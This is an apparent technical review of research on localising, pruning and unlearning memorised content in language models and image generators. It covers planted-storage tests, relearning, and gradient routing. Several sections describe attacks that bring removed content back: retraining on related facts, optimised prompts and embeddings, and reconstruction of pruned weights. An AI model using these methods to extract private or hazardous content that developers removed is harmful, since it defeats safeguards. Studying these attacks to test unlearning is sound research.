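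A likely reason is that an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. For example, if one layer adds 5 to the score of "Seattle", a change elsewhere can add 10 to the score of "Paris". The model then answers "Paris", but the first layer still adds 5 to "Seattle". Hase and colleagues also tested variants of the editing task, including erasing facts. Tracing results matched editing success best in a variant designed to resemble tracing, but even there the choice of layer predicted success much better than tracing did.

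Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit to a model's internal representations at a given location. They found that edits at random locations could work as well as training the whole model towards the desired behaviour. They concluded that a successful local edit gives little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour.

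Comparing localisation methods doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose two methods each select 1,000 neurons and agree on 900. They may have found where the text is stored, or they may both favour neurons that are highly active on all text. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, as with NeMo and Wanda in image generators. Without an independent record of where the content is, researchers can measure only whether the methods agree, and to get such a record they have to put the content there themselves.

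### Planting content in known neurons

Chang and colleagues had models memorise sentences about things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they chose a random 0.1% or 1% of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks and trained only the outgoing weights of these neurons until the model had memorised the sentence. They then measured how many of these neurons each selection method found.

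All five methods did much better than chance, and they ranked in the same order as in the deletion test. The researchers planted 0.1% of the neurons, and Hard Concrete found more than 80% of these in three of the four models, but it had to select 0.5% of all neurons to do so. A developer who pruned every selected neuron would therefore have removed at least four unrelated neurons for each planted one.

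In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing which neurons store facts helps to remove them. They taught two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, facts about TOFU's fictional authors. They stored the facts to be forgotten only in the outgoing weights of a random 10% of feed-forward neurons. They then applied four unlearning methods based on fine-tuning, once to those weights and once to an equally large random set elsewhere.

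Working on the right weights gave no reliable advantage. For one method on the 8-billion-parameter model, the score for the balance between forgetting and retention was 0.619 with the right weights and 0.625 with the wrong ones. None of the differences across methods and models was statistically significant. When Lee and colleagues trained each layer to copy the outputs of a model that had never learned the facts, the wrong weights could reproduce those outputs about as well as the right ones.

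They also tried three existing localisation methods on models that had learned the facts without such a restriction, and all three did worse than a random choice of neurons. Yet Torkzadehmahani et al. (2025), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, fine-tuned only the parameters that their method identified as critical and reported a better balance between unlearning and accuracy than earlier work. Selecting parameters can evidently help in some settings, but this doesn't prove that the selected parameters store the content.

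Unlike pruning, fine-tuning can train one neuron to cancel another's effect. If a planted neuron adds 4 to the score of a private answer, fine-tuning can make a different neuron subtract 4. The output then looks the same as if the planted neuron had been removed, but both contributions remain in the weights. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting from the model's responses and did not test whether further training would undo this cancellation.

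### LACUNA

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, combined planted storage with a test of whether the content comes back. They used OLMo models with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and built the test in four steps:

1. Divide 1,200 invented people into six groups. Give each group its own random 5% of the weights, excluding the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks of the network.
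2. Continue training on a mixture of general text and text about these people. Text about a person changes only that group's weights, while general text can change any weight.
3. Ask the models for email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers, and keep the people whose details they give correctly. Use three groups for the forget set and three for the retain set.
4. Apply an unlearning method and check whether it mainly changed the weights assigned to the forget groups, which together make up 15% of those available.

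The precision score is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups shows more sign of targeted change than a random weight from elsewhere. A method that changes weights indiscriminately scores 0.5, and one that targets perfectly scores 1. Boglioni and colleagues tried several measures of change, such as its size and whether it reversed the change made by planting the content, and used each method's best score.

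They tested three existing methods. SimNPO fine-tunes the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. AlphaEdit changes feed-forward matrices in a few early layers while trying to protect other facts. MemFlex uses gradients to find parts of the model where the forget and retain data call for different changes. The fourth method, OracleGrad, receives the list of planted weights and changes only those, raising the error on the forget set and lowering it on the retain set. The results for email addresses were:

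| Method | Precision, 1B | Precision, 7B | Correct tokens still produced, 1B | Correct tokens still produced, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 63.2% | 37.1% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.6% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 0.512 | 17.7% | 9.8% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 0.911 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Precision was almost the same for the other kinds of record. No existing method scored above 0.516, and OracleGrad stayed between 0.910 and 0.915. OracleGrad's score is high because the method is allowed to change only the planted weights. The experiment's design also partly explains the low scores. The planted weights are scattered at random through the matrices, so a method that selects whole matrices or modules has almost no chance of singling them out. When Boglioni and colleagues measured precision only within the parts that AlphaEdit and MemFlex can edit, the scores did not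 improve.

A model's outputs give little evidence of whether a method has found the parameters that store memorised content. On the 7B model, MemFlex suppressed email addresses as completely as OracleGrad did, but its precision in selecting those parameters was no better than chance.

To see whether removed records would come back, the researchers fine-tuned the treated models on other people's records, which the models had memorised but which belonged to neither set. They then counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set had a detail leak at least once in 200 attempts. A large share of email addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after OracleGrad. Some records returned even with the right weights. They mostly belonged to the same people whose records returned after SimNPO, so some records may be harder to remove.

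Boglioni and colleagues take this as evidence that precise targeting makes removal last, but there are exceptions. SimNPO resisted recovery as well as OracleGrad did for phone and licence numbers, despite its near-chance precision, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the 7B model. OracleGrad more clearly outperformed SimNPO at preserving the 7B model's general abilities, lowering its MMLU score by at most 1.5 points, compared with 25 to 31 points for SimNPO.

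The comparison also lacks an important control. OracleGrad differs from the other methods in both its training objective and the weights it changes, so its success could come from either. Running the same procedure on a random 15% of the weights would separate the two. Lee and colleagues included that kind of control and found no benefit from targeting the right location, but they did not try to bring the content back. The two studies are therefore compatible, since location may make little difference to a model's outputs straight after unlearning and still affect how easily the content returns.

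### Planted and natural storage

Boglioni and colleagues first tried smaller shares of the weights. At 1% and 2% per group, neither model memorised the records well enough to use, and memorisation became reliable only at 5%. In the 1B model, 5% is tens of millions of weights for 200 people.

This doesn't mean that natural memorisation needs 5% of a model. Ordinary training can change whichever weights reduce the error fastest, while the planted records were restricted to a random selection. Models trained without that restriction memorised more. Chang and colleagues used far fewer weights, but they planted one sentence at a time and did not train on general text alongside it. The minimum evidently depends on the setup, and natural memorisation could occupy fewer weights than the planted kind or be spread thinly over many more.

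The training data was also unusually repetitive. About 3.4 billion of the 7.7 billion training tokens came from text and questions about the 1,200 people, or nearly 3 million tokens per person. A real phone number that leaks from a language model may have appeared on only a few web pages. Boglioni and colleagues caution that memories in ordinary models may not always be confined to a narrow location.

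The planted records probably do resemble natural ones in sharing weights with the model's other functions. The chosen weights were already part of a working model, and general text kept training them along with the rest. Suppose one of them was 0.80 before the planting and 0.83 afterwards. Removing the record means moving the weight back towards 0.80, as OracleGrad can do. Setting it to zero would also remove the 0.80 that the model was using for other things. Across all three forget groups, pruning would zero a random 15% of the available weights, so it would be unsafe even if we knew exactly where the records were stored.

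## Whether removed content stays removed

A pruned model that no longer produces a text or picture may still have most of the weights that supported it, so the content can return. Further training may restore it, even if nobody intends this. An unusual input may elicit it without any change to the pruned model. Someone with a copy of the pruned weights may also be able to estimate the deleted values and put them back.

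Tests for all of these can give false alarms, because a model can be taught content it never held. A test should therefore check whether the pruned model recovers the content more easily than a model that never had it would learn it. In the earlier 20-neuron example, pruning one neuron leaves the memorised token with a score of 19 against its rival's 19.5, so training has to raise its score by only a little over 0.5 for the model to recite the passage again. In a model that never learned the passage, those neurons might add nothing to the token's score, and training would have to raise it by more than 19.5.

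Each test of whether content stays removed needs its own control. If the tester trains the pruned model further, a model that never learned the content should get the same training. If the tester searches for unusual inputs that bring the content back, the same search should fail to produce content the model never memorised. If the tester tries to reconstruct deleted weights, the same procedure should not recover the content from a model that never learned it.

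Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show that tests for whether removed content has returned can give large false alarms. They used Phi-1.5, a language model released before the TOFU questions about fictional authors existed. Training it on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors significantly raised its accuracy on questions about the others. The model had never seen any facts about those other authors, so the questions must contain patterns that help with guessing. A tester who saw the same rise in a pruned model might wrongly conclude that deleted facts had returned.

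A prompt can also supply the missing information. In an earlier study by Jakub Łucki and others, an optimised string of 100 tokens raised a treated model's accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits, enough to specify that many correct answers, which takes about 1,430. They trained a copy of a small Llama model until it had memorised the test, then optimised a string on that copy. The same string raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, even though nothing had been removed from that model.

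### Retraining a pruned model

Removed content can return when a model is trained further, which researchers call relearning. Some also use the term for putting related material into the prompt, such as a summary of a book whose content was removed. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), studies consistently find that relearning restores a significant part of the unlearned content.

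Most of those studies concern fine-tuning methods. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested pruning. They used three small language models (DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2) and tried to remove the concept of place names:

1. Fine-tune the model for three epochs, or passes through the training data, to mark the names of people, places and organisations in a text.
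2. Rank all the neurons by how much their average activation on place names differs from their average on other words.
3. Set the weights of the top half of the neurons to zero.
4. Train the pruned model on the original task again, and repeat the ranking at intervals to see which neurons now respond to place names.

They also pruned the same number of random neurons from DistilGPT2. The table gives the F1 score for names of all kinds. F1 combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of names found, and a perfect score is 1.

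| Model and neurons removed | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability and then regained almost all of it in two epochs. A developer who prunes a model and then fine-tunes it on data containing the unwanted content should therefore expect the content to return.

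The experiment doesn't show that the pruned models still held traces of the concept, because it had no control model that was new to the task. The retraining data included labelled place names, and the pruned models recovered in two epochs, which is not much faster than the three epochs the original models took to learn the task.

The pruning was also far from selective. In DistilBERT, the F1 score fell by 95% for place names and by 96% for names of all kinds. In DistilGPT2, random pruning did more damage than pruning the place-name neurons. Lo and colleagues point out that the model recovered more slowly after random pruning, but it started from a lower score and gained more in the first two epochs (0.111, against 0.069).

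The concept came back in a different part of the network, so a developer who checks only the pruned neurons would miss it. Before pruning, the last layer of DistilBERT contained 22% of the neurons that responded most strongly to place names, more than any other layer. After retraining, it contained 9%, and the fourth of the six layers had the largest share, at 20%. In DistilGPT2, the largest share moved from the last layer to the one before it, and in GPT-2 the concept spread fairly evenly over the layers.

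Whether the concept's shift to earlier layers depends on which neurons were pruned is less clear. Lo and colleagues report that random pruning of DistilGPT2 did not cause the shift. But in one of their tables, 26% of the most responsive neurons in the unpruned model are in the last layer, while in the table for random pruning the figure for the unpruned model is only 7%. The two figures should be about the same. If the columns of the second table are in the wrong order, random pruning caused nearly the same shift as targeted pruning.

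Neurons that took over the concept had often responded to something similar before. One neuron in DistilBERT originally responded most to words such as "Bronze", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs, the words it responded to most included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and after eight epochs it responded to both "Malaysian" and "Bronze". This suggests a pruned model can relearn a concept quickly by adapting neurons for related concepts, even if no part of the original remains. Lo and colleagues caution that a neuron's old and new roles are only loosely related.

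### Retraining on some of the removed facts

A tester can avoid teaching the model the answers by training it on other material. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) requires that the training data in its relearning tests give no direct information about the test questions. LACUNA similarly retrained on the records of people outside the forget set, and some of the deleted records still came back.

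Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, turn this idea into a general test. They first define complete removal. Suppose a model has learned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If *Y* is the correct answer, θ the trained weights and *U* the unlearning method, removal is complete when

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

The left side is the mutual information, which measures how much the treated weights reveal about the answer. When it is zero, changing the year the organisation was founded would not predictably change the treated weights. If the two years are equally likely beforehand and an attacker with the weights can name the right one 90% of the time, the weights still contain at least 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to specify the answer.

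Nobody can compute how much of the removed content remains in a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another and apply an unlearning method to all of them. They then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. Retraining may reverse a general tendency to withhold or garble such answers, but it can't supply a fact that the model no longer holds. This test is easier to interpret than measuring how long relearning takes, because nobody knows how many training steps a model should need if the content is really gone. Some methods would also do well on a measure of relearning time because they slow fine-tuning, even though they remove nothing.

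The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Three covered facts from the model's original training: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and questions on hazardous topics. The fourth consisted of randomly generated birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had to teach the model by fine-tuning. For each set, they retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157. They compared three unlearning methods:

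- Gradient difference raises the model's error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.
- RMU disturbs the activations in some layers when the prompt concerns the forgotten topic.
- The third method trains the model on wrong answers.

They measured the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

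For facts learned in the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, counting only settings that reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Guessing inflates this figure somewhat, but 88% is far above what guessing alone would produce. With four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, so if the original model scored 80%, the recovery rate would be about 31% even after perfect removal.

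Stronger unlearning can badly damage a model without removing the target content. Deeb and Roger applied RMU so aggressively to the questions about years that accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, but retraining still recovered most of the forgotten answers.

On the birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but this time the other two methods stayed below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so the other two methods may have removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, tests that first teach a model facts about fictional people, as TOFU does, may make removal look more lasting than it would be for content from the original training.

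They also checked that the test can detect information that is certainly still there. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

Feng and colleagues also cite a result from Łucki's study. A model treated with RMU scored 29.9% on the biology test. Training it on just five examples from the retain set raised its score to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Five examples can hardly teach a model the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge must have survived the treatment.

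Deeb and Roger did not test pruning, and their method would suit some kinds of pruning better than others. If a developer has removed neurons that handle phone numbers in general, retraining on some numbers may rebuild that shared function and bring back the others. But if the developer removed separate neurons for each number, retraining on some would do little to restore the rest, even where much of the information survived. Deeb and Roger mention this weakness. A low recovery rate therefore doesn't prove that the content is gone, although a high one is good evidence that it remains.

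Feng and colleagues found that models tended to relearn removed content from fewer examples when the examples had the same format as the data used for unlearning. A tester who retrains only on ordinary prose might therefore miss content that retraining on multiple-choice questions would bring back.

A reader of *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger's post about the paper, objects that the test is too strict. The reader suggests that even a perfect removal of everything about Harry Potter might leave a gap shaped so that a little training on the subject would restore the rest. Roger replies that if training can restore it that easily, an attacker might be able to do so too.

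The dispute matters more for some kinds of content than others. The Harry Potter books form a connected story, so a model could infer part of it from the rest. Random birthdays have no such connections, so a model that can recover the right year after removal still contains the information. Skills are harder still to assess, and Deeb and Roger say their test can't assess the removal of coding ability because programming is hard to divide into pieces that don't help with one another.

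### Optimised inputs for image generators

The most direct evidence on pruning comes from image generators. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested whether memorised pictures remain in a model after pruning with either NeMo, which removes neurons that respond abnormally to the pictures' captions, or Wanda, which removes individual weights with high scores. The team included Hintersdorf and Struppek, who had developed NeMo.

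An image generator turns a caption into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which guides how it creates the picture. Ordinary users can change the embedding only by changing the caption. Kowalczuk and colleagues left the pruned weights unchanged and adjusted the embedding directly, in small steps, to bring the model's output closer to a known memorised picture. If the picture soon reappeared, the remaining weights must have contained much of what the model needed to produce it.

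The main experiment tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 112 training pictures that the model copies almost exactly. The model generated ten images for each picture, each from different starting noise. A picture counted as reproduced if at least one of the ten scored above 0.7 on a standard measure of similarity to the original.

| Model | Reproduced from caption | Reproduced from optimised input |
|---|---|---|
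| No pruning | 98% | – |
| NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Wanda | 0% | 72% |

In tests that used only captions, Wanda appeared to remove every picture and NeMo most of them. Optimised inputs still recovered almost three quarters of the pictures after pruning with Wanda and nearly all of them after NeMo.

This result would mean little if the method could make the model produce any picture at all. In fact it can, given enough steps. The embedding contains 59,136 numbers, while the model's internal description of a picture contains only 16,384, so the input has ample room to specify a picture the model never memorised. Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore compared how quickly the two kinds of picture appeared:

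| Steps of optimisation | Memorised, after NeMo | Memorised, after Wanda | Never memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 79% | 18% | 0% |
| 25 | 94% | 49% | 0% |
| 50 | 99% | 72–73% | 0–2% |
| 100 | 100% | 86% | 8% |
| 150 | 99% | 91% | 25% |

The main test had a limit of 50 steps because the difference between memorised and non-memorised pictures is very clear by then. Pictures that the model had never memorised typically took about 500 steps. Pictures that the model itself had generated from ordinary captions still took about 200, which suggests that the memorised pictures were not just easier to draw.

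The control isn't perfect, since Kowalczuk and colleagues compared different pictures within one model, but the choice of pictures alone seems unlikely to explain a gap between 99% and at most 2%. A more direct control would measure how easily a model retrained without the memorised pictures produces them. *The Unseen Threat* compares unlearned and retrained models on slightly altered examples from the forget set, and finds that an unlearned model may still recognise some that a retrained model does not.

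The test requires full access to the model and a copy of the picture, so a stranger couldn't use it to discover unknown private images. It matters most when a developer publishes the weights or has to show that a picture is no longer in the model. Kowalczuk and colleagues also tried an existing attack that searches for a sequence of words instead of adjusting the embedding, but it recovered no memorised pictures after pruning. They accept that pruning gives useful protection against ordinary prompts.

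The results also hold for a second model and a second kind of memorisation. Stable Diffusion 2.0 reproduced 6% of 32 memorised pictures from their captions after NeMo and none after Wanda. Optimised inputs raised these rates to 100% after NeMo and 53% after Wanda. The team also tested 388 pictures of which the first model copies only part, such as the background or an object. Optimised inputs made the model copy the foreground in 35% of cases after NeMo and 24% after Wanda, compared with 7% for pictures it had never memorised.

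### Different weights for the same picture

Kowalczuk and colleagues then tested whether NeMo and Wanda would select the same weights when different inputs produced the same picture. For one memorised picture, they started from 100 random embeddings and optimised each until the model reproduced the picture. The optimised embeddings remained widely scattered. They then ran each method separately on each embedding to select weights.

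Agreement between two selections is the number of weights in both divided by the number in either. If two selections of 100 weights share 75, for example, they contain 125 different weights and their agreement is 0.6. Wanda's agreement was below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others, but the high values are misleading because a layer with no selected weights counts as perfect agreement. NeMo selected no neurons in three of the seven layers, and most of the neurons it did select were in the first.

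The weights selected for different inputs that produce the same picture agreed about as much as those selected for captions of different memorised pictures. If these weights stored the picture, agreement should have been much higher among inputs that produce the same one.

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't store memorised pictures in a small subset of weights. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because both methods choose weights by their activations, which depend on the input. Low agreement shows that the methods find weights related to the input rather than a fixed location for the picture. A small set of weights common to all the inputs could still exist without either method finding it. The experiment also used only one picture.

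Repeated pruning doesn't find such a set either, at least with NeMo. The researchers pruned the neurons it selected, searched for new inputs that brought the pictures back, and pruned again. In the fifth round, new inputs still reproduced 99% of the pictures.

### Pruning more weights, or changing all of them

Wanda can remove the pictures more thoroughly by pruning more weights. The standard version takes the top 1% of weights as candidates, and Kowalczuk and colleagues raised this share in stages. They measured image quality with FID, which compares statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. A lower score is better, and the original model scored 14.4.

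| Share of weights | Recovered with optimised inputs | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 16.9 |
| 2% | 54% | 18.2 |
| 3% | 32% | 20.4 |
| 5% | 8% | 25.5 |
| 10% | 1% | 37.3 |

Pruning ten times as many weights nearly eliminated recovery but more than doubled the FID score. Part of the fall in recovery may reflect this damage, since a model that generates poor images in general will also reproduce memorised ones poorly. The pruned model did especially poorly on subjects related to the memorised pictures. Given paraphrases of the memorised captions, it produced pictures that matched the text less well than before and differed greatly from the original model's. The weights that Wanda removed were evidently also needed to generate the people and objects in those pictures.

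Fine-tuning the whole model worked much better. Kowalczuk and colleagues first generated substitutes for each memorised picture, with similar content but different details. They then searched for inputs that reproduced the original and trained the model to produce the substitutes from those inputs. They repeated the search in every epoch and also trained on ordinary captioned pictures to preserve general ability. After five epochs, optimised inputs recovered only 2% of the pictures. The FID score, a measure of image quality for which lower is better, improved slightly from 14.4 to 13.6. When the researchers trained the model further on other images, the recovery rate was 3%.

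The 2% figure may be too low, because the training used the same kind of optimised input as the test. A different attack might recover more. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the method left 6% of the pictures recoverable.

Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute the success to changing all the weights. The same approach failed with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. But SISS, an existing method that also fine-tunes the whole image-generating network, left 39% of the pictures recoverable, so changing all the weights isn't enough. The repeated search for new inputs probably mattered too. Two other fine-tuning methods, designed to remove broad concepts such as nudity or an artistic style, left 97% and 98% recoverable.

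Language models show a similar weakness. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) found that strategic prompts still drew out the targeted information in 73% to 84% of attempts after unlearning with four fine-tuning methods, compared with 87.5% before (summarised in Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, 2026).

### Reconstructing the removed weights

Content may also return without a special input or any new training data. In *Roots Beneath the Cut*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that pruned image generators can regain erased concepts without retraining. Average accuracy on those concepts rose from 8% to 54%. This risk mainly concerns developers who publish a pruned model, because restoring the concepts requires access to the weights. If they have already published the unpruned model, anyone who kept a copy can use that instead.

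## Training a model so that content can be cut out later

The methods described so far search a finished model for the weights that hold unwanted content, and they often miss some of them. A developer who controls the training can instead choose beforehand which weights may learn the content, then delete those weights after training. LACUNA used this kind of masked training to plant records in known weights. This section covers its use for removing content.

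### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, suggest that pruned models relearn so quickly because the right weights are very hard to find afterwards. Their method for language models has four steps:

1. Add new neurons with random weights to some of the model's layers. These neurons are reserved for the unwanted content.
2. Label the training text that concerns this content.
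3. Train the model from scratch, with all neurons taking part in every prediction. On labelled text, multiply the slopes by a mask before updating the weights, so that the original neurons in those layers learn little or nothing from it.
4. Delete the reserved neurons, then fine-tune briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

In an example with four weights, A and B feed original neurons, and C and D feed reserved ones. Each update subtracts 0.1 times the slope times the mask.

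| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at the start | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Slopes on ordinary text | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights after the update | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Slopes on labelled text | 3 | 1 | −4 | −2 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights after the update | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Weights after pruning | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Without the mask, the labelled text would also have lowered A to 0 and B to 0.8, and pruning C and D would have left those changes in place.

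Cloud and colleagues first tested gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model they trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the data. When all of these stories were labeled, leaving them out of the training data held up best against retraining. Gradient routing did no better than RMU once they accounted for the general damage it caused. But when some of the forget stories were unlabeled, gradient routing removed more than any other method tested, even after retraining on 64 of those stories. It also made the model worse at the other stories, and the harm grew with the amount of text they routed.

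The advantage with missing labels is surprising, because unlabelled forget stories update every weight. Cloud and colleagues attribute it to an effect they call absorption. A reserved neuron that has learned from labelled text when to predict "forest" also helps with unlabelled stories about forests. The model then makes smaller errors on those stories, so the gradients for the other weights are smaller and those weights learn less about forests.

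Another of their experiments fits this explanation. In a model with 303 million parameters, they restricted learning from the token "California" to one position in the list of numbers that the layers share. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that position also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the mask did not apply to them.

The method was less precise in a larger, 0.7-billion-parameter model. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons multiplied perplexity by about 5.4 on texts about hazardous biology and by about 7 on ordinary web text, so it initially harmed general performance more than performance on the target topic. After brief training on web text to repair the damage and some retraining on two of the biology texts, perplexity was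 20% above its original level on the biology texts and 3% above it on web text. The remaining difference shows that the removal was somewhat selective, but most of the initial effect on biology was easy to reverse.

### Why strict masking does harm

Ghosal and colleagues tried a stricter version to isolate memorised passages. Repeated passages could change only the reserved neurons in the feed-forward blocks, and all other text could change only the remaining neurons. In the four-weight example, a repeated passage would update C and D, and other text would update A and B.

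The model learned more slowly than a normally trained one and was worse at predicting new text, even with all its neurons in place. Models also learn grammar and vocabulary from repeated passages, but the mask prevented the general neurons from doing so.

Deleting the reserved neurons then made the model even worse, and the longer the model had trained, the greater the harm. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to co-adaptation. The mask controls which weights change, but the reserved neurons still contribute to every prediction. Suppose the right score for an ordinary token is 10 and a reserved neuron adds 3 to it. The general neurons then learn to supply only 7, so the score is 3 too low once the reserved neuron is gone. Ghosal and colleagues proved that, in a simple two-layer linear network, deleting the reserved neuron does not recover the model that training without the memorised example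 would have produced. Their analysis also predicts that the difference grows with further training.

### Example-tied dropout and Memorization Sinks

An earlier method, example-tied dropout, avoids part of this problem by switching neurons off during training. Maini and colleagues proposed it in their 2023 study of where image classifiers store wrong labels. The method keeps some neurons on for every picture and assigns each picture a fixed set of the others, which are on only when the network trains on that picture. Ordinary dropout instead chooses neurons at random at each step. Switching off all the picture-specific neurons after training lowered accuracy on memorised examples from 100% to 3%.

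Ghosal and colleagues built on this work for language models. In their main small-scale experiment, 70% of the neurons in each feed-forward block were on for every passage. The other 30% formed a pool of "memorization sinks". Each training passage had an identifier that switched on the same 30% of this pool whenever the passage appeared. In the four-weight example, one passage might update A, B and C, and another A, B and D. After training, the researchers deleted the whole pool.

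Under this design, shared neurons can learn general skills from repeated passages, but they could also memorise the passages. Ghosal and colleagues argue that they mostly don't. Many texts reinforce a rule of grammar, but only the passage itself reinforces its exact wording, and updates from other texts partly erase that wording between repeats. A passage's sinks are off for most other texts, so they keep more of what they learned. Once the sinks can predict the passage, the error on it is small and the shared neurons have little left to learn from it. The researchers checked this with a single passage that appeared every 40 training steps. The error on it kept rising and falling sharply in a normally trained model, but varied less in a model with sinks.

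Because most sinks are off at any given step, the shared neurons also depend on them less, which reduces co-adaptation.

The small experiment used 100 children's stories that each appeared 128 times and 20,000 stories that appeared once. With its sinks deleted, the model predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained model and better than one that had never seen the repeated stories. On the repeated stories, the normally trained model's error was close to zero. The model with deleted sinks had about 66% of the error of a model that hadn't memorised them, so its shared neurons still held some of the memorised content.

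Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens of mostly web text, with some repeated children's stories mixed in. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap in error between repeated and new stories. The models performed at least as well on new stories as a model trained on deduplicated data. These training runs were short, using one to three tokens per parameter, whereas a common rule of thumb calls for about 20. Longer runs would be a better test, since the harm from deletion grew with training in the strict version.

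In smaller tests, the method reduced general ability less in larger models than in smaller ones. It still worked when 10% of the repeats had the wrong identifier, but isolated much less of the memorised content when 50% did. A developer therefore needs a fairly reliable way to recognise copies of the same passage. Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could still extract the passages after deletion.

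The design is better suited to removing all memorised passages than to removing just one. There are far fewer sinks than passages, so many passages share each sink. If the identifiers select sinks at random, deleting the sinks of one passage also deletes about 30% of the sinks of every other passage.

### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version of gradient routing for whole subjects, such as biology. Their method reserves some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer and sorts the training text into three groups. The table shows what happens to each group, with A and B as ordinary weights and C and D as reserved ones.

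| Label on the text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | On | C and D |
| No label | On | A, B, C and D |
| Safe | Off | A and B |

Training on safe text with the reserved weights turned off prepares the model for their deletion, which should limit co-adaptation. Only a small part of the data needs to be labeled safe, such as 10% of the other articles in the biology experiment.

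Shilov and colleagues also mask updates at a different point. Cloud and colleagues blocked the slopes at the neurons' outputs. This protects the weights that feed an ordinary neuron, but labelled text can still change the weights that carry the neuron's output onward. It also distorts the updates to earlier layers, because their slopes pass through the blocked neurons. Shilov and colleagues instead compute all the slopes normally, then set those of the ordinary weights to zero just before the update. In their biology experiment, a model trained with the original method was only about as good as one that had completed 20% of a normal training run on data without biology articles.

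One experiment tested how well Spanish could be removed from a model when some of the Spanish training text had no label. The model had 64 million parameters and was trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled. After the weights set aside for Spanish were deleted, the model was as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on the English stories and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. Measured as a share of the unlabelled tokens, less than 1% of the Spanish had leaked into the ordinary weights. The leak was at most 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

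But the researchers chose the unlabelled stories at random, so they resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual texts, and the reserved weights may not help much in predicting them.

The biology experiment used labels from a real classifier. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. They expressed the results as the share of a normal training run that would give the same performance:

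| Kind of text | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, strict masking | 15% | 1% |
| Biology, looser masking | 70% | 12% |

With strict masking, the model had learned little biology even before the deletion, so most of the effect came from confining the subject to a few weights rather than from pruning them. This matters to a developer who wants to give trusted users the full model and everyone else the pruned one. The looser version reserved more neurons and also let biology text change the token embeddings and the feed-forward blocks' outgoing weights.

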